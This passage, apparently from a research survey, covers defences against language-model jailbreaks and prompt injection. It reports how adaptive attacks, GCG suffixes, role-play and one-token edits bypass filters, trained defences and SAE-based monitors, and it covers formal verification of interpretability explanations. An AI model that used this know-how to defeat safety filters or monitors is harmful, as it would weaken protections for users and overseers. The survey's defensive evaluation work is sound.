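| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95 |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98 |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100 |
| Training | StruQ | 100 |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90 each |
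| Filter | PIGuard | 71 |
| Secret test of the input | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret test of the input | MELON | 95 |

Older attacks from a fixed set had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. MELON relies on a prompt hidden from the attacker, but attacks that used no knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time.

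The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the defences, the participants between them succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, because a success by any one of them counted, but it shows that a defence can survive an automated attack yet be easy for somebody to break.

The 12 defences were tested in different ways, so their rates can't be used to rank them. None of them began with a diagnosis of how attacks work inside the model, and a repair based on a correct diagnosis might do better. JBShield began with such a diagnosis, but adaptive attacks still raised its failure rate from zero to about a quarter. Adaptive attacks sometimes fail, though. A newly trained attacker never succeeded against two of the five models that had undergone activation consistency training.

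### Why a failed attack proves less for language models

A failed attack on an image classifier is some evidence that the classifier is robust, because the threat model limits the changes an attacker can make and automated searches find better attacks within those limits than people do. Rando and colleagues argue that neither condition holds for language models. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes gradients a poor guide for automated searches, and the best attacks often come from people using role-play or persuasion. An automated attack may therefore fail against a repaired chatbot because the repair is good or because the search was weak.

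A defence can also pass a test without being effective. If it filters replies with a model similar to the one that judges the test, it will block the replies the judge would have counted as harmful. Both models may miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will then get a nearly perfect score. Comparisons over time are difficult too, because companies update closed models without announcing it, so researchers may not be able to repeat an attack on the same system.

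Some tests avoid the problem of defining harm. In the test for StruQ, an attack succeeds if it makes the model print a particular phrase, which a program can check exactly. *The Attacker Moves Second* also describes checking successful attacks by hand. These checks make a successful attack easier to recognise, but they don't help show that no attack exists.

### Fine-tuning, scale and new architectures

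Developers often fine-tune a model after releasing it, and a repair has to keep working when they do. Some evidence suggests that directions can remain effective after fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added to a model's activations. In most cases, vectors trained on one version of a Qwen or Llama model also helped other versions of the same size. The researchers who identified the harmfulness direction report that it still worked after attackers had fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

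Circuits may not remain stable when a model is fine-tuned. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) follows attention head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, which helps to copy the right name in the indirect object task. As the model was fine-tuned on that task, other components compensated more for the head's removal, an effect called self-repair. Removing the head would therefore tell a defender less about its importance after fine-tuning than before. A repair that relies on removing a head could also lose its effect if other components compensate.

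Researchers have tried transferring directions from small models to larger ones instead of finding them again. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to fit a linear map between the activations of a small and a large model from the same family, then use it to transfer a steering vector. *VERS* (2026) tests this idea with a direction that makes reasoning models write less and express less doubt. The researchers found the direction in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and it worked in every larger Qwen3 model they tried, up to 235 billion parameters. They had to fit a new map and choose a new strength for each model.

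The explanations transferred less well than the direction did. *VERS* includes one tool that describes activations in words and another that reconstructs the activations from the description. The reconstructions captured 63% of the variation in the small model's activations but only 33% to 39% in two larger models. A defender could therefore have a direction that works in a new model but a much poorer explanation of what it does there.

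There is less evidence that findings carry over between architectures. Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but they calculated the directions anew for each model. Their procedure worked across families, though a defender would still have to repeat the diagnosis for each model. Some lessons from small models may not carry over at all. GPT-2, the subject of much circuit research, is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find layers correcting each other. A repair that works in GPT-2 could therefore fail in Llama because the next layer reverses it.

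None of these studies transferred a repair against jailbreaks to a new model and then attacked that model. If Wollschläger and colleagues are right that larger models have more directions that control refusal, those models could also be harder to repair.

### A test of generalisation

A convincing test would withhold some kinds of attack from everyone who designs the repair. For example, the defender could diagnose the weakness using suffixes, role-play and rewritten requests, then test the repair on requests hidden in code and on long conversations. Repeating the process with different kinds of attack withheld would show whether the result depends on which ones were chosen. The defender has to tune everything, including layers and thresholds, using only the kinds of attack in the diagnosis.

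A repair needs to be tested on new kinds of attack, not just new prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) evaluates a defence on 200 held-out prompts, half of them jailbreaks. But the training jailbreaks came from the same collection, and both sets consist mostly of role-play and instructions to ignore the rules. The researchers leave other families of attack for future work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes closer, with a test on 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 1,200 GCG prompts, kinds of attack that its detectors had not seen. A monitor that separates the adversarial part of a prompt from the rest caught four times as many of these as a detector that kept learning from new data, though it did worse on them than on familiar jailbreaks.

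Those 2,800 prompts combine only 56 suffixes with 50 harmful requests, and the suffixes come from two methods. For a claim about new families, the number of families matters more than the number of prompts. If a share $q$ of all attack families would break a repair, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen families does so is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $q$:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

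A repair that survives attacks from five held-out families could still fail against up to 45% of all attack families, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 26% with ten families and about 10% with 30. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume families are sampled at random, and attackers don't choose them that way.

The test also needs adaptive attackers, both people and programs, who know how the repair works. The results should state how many attempts they were allowed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds within 40 attempts 33% of the time and within 100 attempts 63% of the time, so a curve showing success against the number of attempts would be more useful than a single rate. The defender should repeat the experiment on several models, and with several random seeds if the repair involves training, because one lucky run can look like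 a general result.

Tests of a repair should also include ordinary use. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attempt to stop an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. The researchers added a harmfulness direction to the activations of a small Qwen model. The best settings restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. This made the repair unusable, although the same representation caught every harmful prompt without a false alarm when they used it only to detect the attack.

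### The value of making attacks harder

Hardly any security measure stops every attacker, so a repair that sometimes fails may still be useful. If it lowers the chance of success from 50% to 1% per attempt, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of 2. Each attempt takes time and gives the company another opportunity to notice the attacker and close the account. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly acknowledges that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

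How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that what harm an adversary might cause, and how, depends on the domain. Needing a hundred attempts may deter someone acting on impulse but not a group planning a serious crime. Attacks also become much easier if one person publishes a prompt that works on many requests, because everyone else can copy it. *The Attacker Moves Second* sets a stricter standard, arguing that an evaluation should measure the strength of the defence and not the limits of the attacker. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day offers no true computational security. A developer who claims only to have made attacks harder should measure how many attempts, hours of skilled work and hours of computing time they take, and measure again once a successful attack becomes public.

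## Whether the explanation itself holds under attack

An attacker can also defeat an interpretability-guided repair by making the explanation behind it wrong. Suppose a defender finds that a chatbot refuses when its features for dangerous chemistry are active, and builds a repair that strengthens those features whenever they activate. The repair has no effect if an attacker can word a request so that the features stay inactive while the model still interprets the request correctly.

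A feature-level explanation may fail under attack because it usually describes a second network that stands in for part of the model, such as an SAE or a transcoder. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and approximates its output using a few active features. Researchers fit both SAEs and transcoders to ordinary text, which attacks rarely resemble. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of small transformers matched the originals well on data like the training data but less well on new kinds of data.

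The risk depends on how the repair uses the features. If the repair reads SAE features from every prompt, an attacker can target the SAE as well as the model. But a defender who uses the features once, to choose which attention heads to edit, only needs them to be accurate for the attacks under study. The refusal direction avoids the problem because it comes from the model's own activations, without an SAE.

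### Paraphrases and the top 20 features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested SAEs and transcoders from five families of open models. They took sentences from a standard collection of text, picked an ambiguous word in each, and changed the words before it in one of three ways. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence.

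They then compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after the change, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features. If the sets share 10 of their 20 features, $J$ is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in the layer where it was lowest, and for single synonyms also the average over all layers.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym, worst layer | One synonym, average | All synonyms, worst layer | Rephrased, worst layer |
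|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means eight or nine of the top 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about two do. Neither type of replacement network is consistently better. GPT-2's transcoder held up much better than its SAE, but Gemma 2's SAE held up better than its transcoder.

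However, these overlaps don't belong to real sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point with the lowest overlap. If one paraphrase raises the first coordinate and another raises the second, the box includes a point where both are high, even if no paraphrase produces it. With hundreds of coordinates, someone who can only write prompts may be unable to produce most of the points in the box.

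The same applies to the paper's main example, a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff built a box from paraphrases, such as one that replaced "someone" with "somebody", and found a point in it where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A monitor using the features at that point might let the request through, but the example doesn't show that replacing "someone" with "somebody" would have that effect.

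A change in the features isn't always a mistake, either. A faithful replacement should change when the underlying model behaves differently, and that model's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

### Attacks that change one token

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that real text can mislead an SAE. It adapts GCG, the gradient search behind many jailbreak suffixes, to attack the SAEs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The search could change or add only one token.

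The attack reduced the overlap between the original and new sets of active features to roughly 20% to 30%. In other tests, it nearly doubled the overlap with the features active for an unrelated text. Attempts to switch off a particular feature succeeded about 90% of the time.

Li and colleagues checked whether the model had changed as well by training linear probes on the model's own activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the attacks, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 for harmful prompts. The information was still in the model, although the SAE now represented it differently.

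This is a further reason to prefer a linear probe for detecting harmful prompts, but the comparison is biased towards the probe because the search targeted the SAE. A probe for one broad property also can't show that the rest of the activations stayed the same.

Ordinary rewording did less damage. When Li and colleagues had another model swap one word for a synonym, the overlap fell by about 30%, but none of the strongest features they tracked switched off. An explanation that rests on a few strong features may therefore survive accidental rewording but fail when an attacker searches for a token that breaks it.

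Part of the fragility comes from the way many SAEs select active features. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change can turn off a feature near the cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a feature that ranked 128th, the last active place, on a sentence about the band BIGBANG. On a paraphrase of that sentence, the feature fell to 155th and missed the cut-off by only 0.022.

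Chance also affects which features an SAE learns. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, which is also a problem for SAE-based measures of superposition. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the useful signal, and that the rest mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A defender could train several SAEs and base a repair only on features that appear in all of them.

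Changing how SAEs are trained can help too. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced tokens during training. This narrowed the gap between the SAEs' performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, though an attacker's prompts are a harder test than unfamiliar data.

### Bounding the error of a replacement network

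Ladner and Althoff also use formal verification, which bounds a replacement network's error at every point in a region at once, including points that no attack has tried. For a transcoder, they try to prove that

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the box of activations, $\mathrm{TC}$ is the transcoder and $\delta$ is the largest error allowed in any coordinate. For an SAE, they compare $h$ with its reconstruction. The procedure has four steps.

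1. Run the model on the paraphrases of a sentence and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate in one layer. These values define the box.
2. Join the MLP layer and the transcoder into a single network whose output is the difference between them.
3. Pass the whole box through this network. Linear steps are easy to compute for a set of points. At each nonlinear step, the verifier replaces the curve with a straight line and an error margin wide enough to contain the curve. For inputs between −1 and 3, for instance, ReLU always lies between $0.75x$ and $0.75x + 0.75$.
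4. Check whether every possible output lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. If it does, try a smaller $\delta$, and if not, try a larger one.

The margins make the verified bound larger than the true worst error. An attack inside the box finds an error that does occur, so the true worst error lies between the attack's result and the bound. In GPT-2, both numbers rose in the later layers, so the replacement networks are less faithful there and the verifier's margins can't explain the whole trend.

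Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This lowered the verified bound by about 90%, but the median bound was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. In layer 1, the original SAE had a verified bound below 1, though errors in different layers aren't strictly comparable.

The retraining also made the median bound worse for inputs that had hardly changed, raising it from 11 to 30 in a box that allowed each coordinate to move by only 0.01. In a box ten times as wide, the retraining lowered the bound from 320 to 95.

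A smaller error did not make the explanation much more stable. The verifier can calculate the lowest and highest values each feature could take in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. After retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 met this condition. The others might also stay, but these bounds don't guarantee it. Ladner and Althoff attribute the instability to GPT-2 itself, which is plausible given how often its predictions changed.

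The top-20 measure also fits the retrained SAE poorly. That SAE has only about 14 active features on a typical clean input, down from 74, so its top 20 will usually include some inactive ones.

These guarantees cover one layer at a time, within a box around recorded activations. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that everything one layer can produce falls inside the box for the next. They haven't shown this, and in layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small. A replacement network can also match the model closely but have no feature for a particular danger, so a person reading its features would miss it.

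### Circuits that hold over a region

Circuits can fail in a similar way, even though they consist of the model's own components. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. The circuit for the indirect object task failed to match the model on some ordinary prompts of the kind it was supposed to explain.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied verification to circuits in small image classifiers. They first found circuits by the usual method, which removes components as long as the output stays close to the full model's on sample images. Across four datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of these circuits kept their output close to the full model's under every small change to the images.

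Hadad and colleagues then repeated the search, removing a component only if a verifier could prove that the circuit would still match throughout the region. All the resulting circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger than those from the usual method. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 19 filters (the components of this kind of network), compared with 16. But each search took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

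### From an explanation to a proof

A more ambitious use of interpretability is to prove something about the model's behaviour on all its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) did this for 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers. Each model outputs the largest of four input numbers between 0 and 63.

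Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this minimum is valid for any weights. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs to get the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. This requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. For inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about as much computation as training GPT-4, according to Jason Gross in a podcast interview with Filan (2025), in *40*.

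Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by studying how the models work. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. For models with this structure, they proved that the model must answer a sequence correctly if it answers certain simpler sequences correctly, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler sequences guaranteed 95.3% accuracy with about four million times fewer operations.

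Treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number could shorten the proof further, with the program assuming the worst about everything this left out. One such proof cut the number of operations by another factor of 16 but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy, and a version that simplified attention further guaranteed 31.6%. The models were as accurate as before, so the guarantees fell because the proofs could rule out fewer errors.

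Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is structureless noise. A network contains many small numbers that seem to do nothing, and their effects usually cancel. If 100 such terms each have a size of 0.1 and random signs, their sum is typically about 1. A proof that can't show they cancel has to allow for a sum of 10, and these allowances grow as they pass through the network. Adversarial examples exploit the same difference between random and worst-case changes.

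### Proofs as a test of understanding

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations of 100 networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A program builds an idealised network from each explanation, measures how far the right answer outscores the others, and calculates how much the real network could differ. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the difference could reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right.

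Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and establishing the guarantee took about a third as long as testing every input. An earlier explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The earlier researchers' causal interventions had not exposed this weakness. When Wu and colleagues ran them on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, the results still favoured that explanation.

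An explanation that has passed the usual experiments could therefore still mislead a defender. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is less informative, because the explanation may be partly right and the method of proof too crude. But for many of the networks where their proof failed, they found that the weights did not match their explanation.

These networks have an MLP layer, unlike the models that find the largest number. The networks that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes* have one too. In their networks, each neuron acts like a rectangle under a curve, and together the neurons approximate the area under it. The researchers could bound the error of this approximation without running the network on every pair of numbers. They argue that an unexplained MLP layer leaves a large surface for attack.

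### What a proof could offer a defender

These proofs all concern toy networks with one layer or one hidden layer. Gross told Filan about a plan to reach larger models with crosscoders, which are SAEs that cover several layers at once. The proof would treat the crosscoder as the model, bound its errors, and check how pairs of features interact. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so a dictionary of 30 million features, the size Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has about 450 trillion pairs. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but the problem of noise remains unsolved.

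A proof would cover inputs nobody has tried, which no set of test attacks can do. But a guarantee of 95.3% average accuracy on 16.8 million inputs still allows almost 800,000 errors, and an attacker needs only one. Gross says it would be easy to use the same strategy to give dangerous inputs more weight or to prove that no failure exists, but the bounds might be much worse.

The defender also needs a precise definition of failure, and none exists for harmful replies. A proof could cover a narrower property, such as never printing a particular password, but it would apply to only one set of weights. After fine-tuning, the developer could run the same program on the new weights, but it might no longer give a useful guarantee if the mechanism had changed.

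An estimate might be easier to obtain than a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights instead of running the network on many inputs. The researchers hope that such methods will let developers estimate the probability of a rare, dangerous output and train a model to avoid it, even if it never occurs during training. So far, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights.
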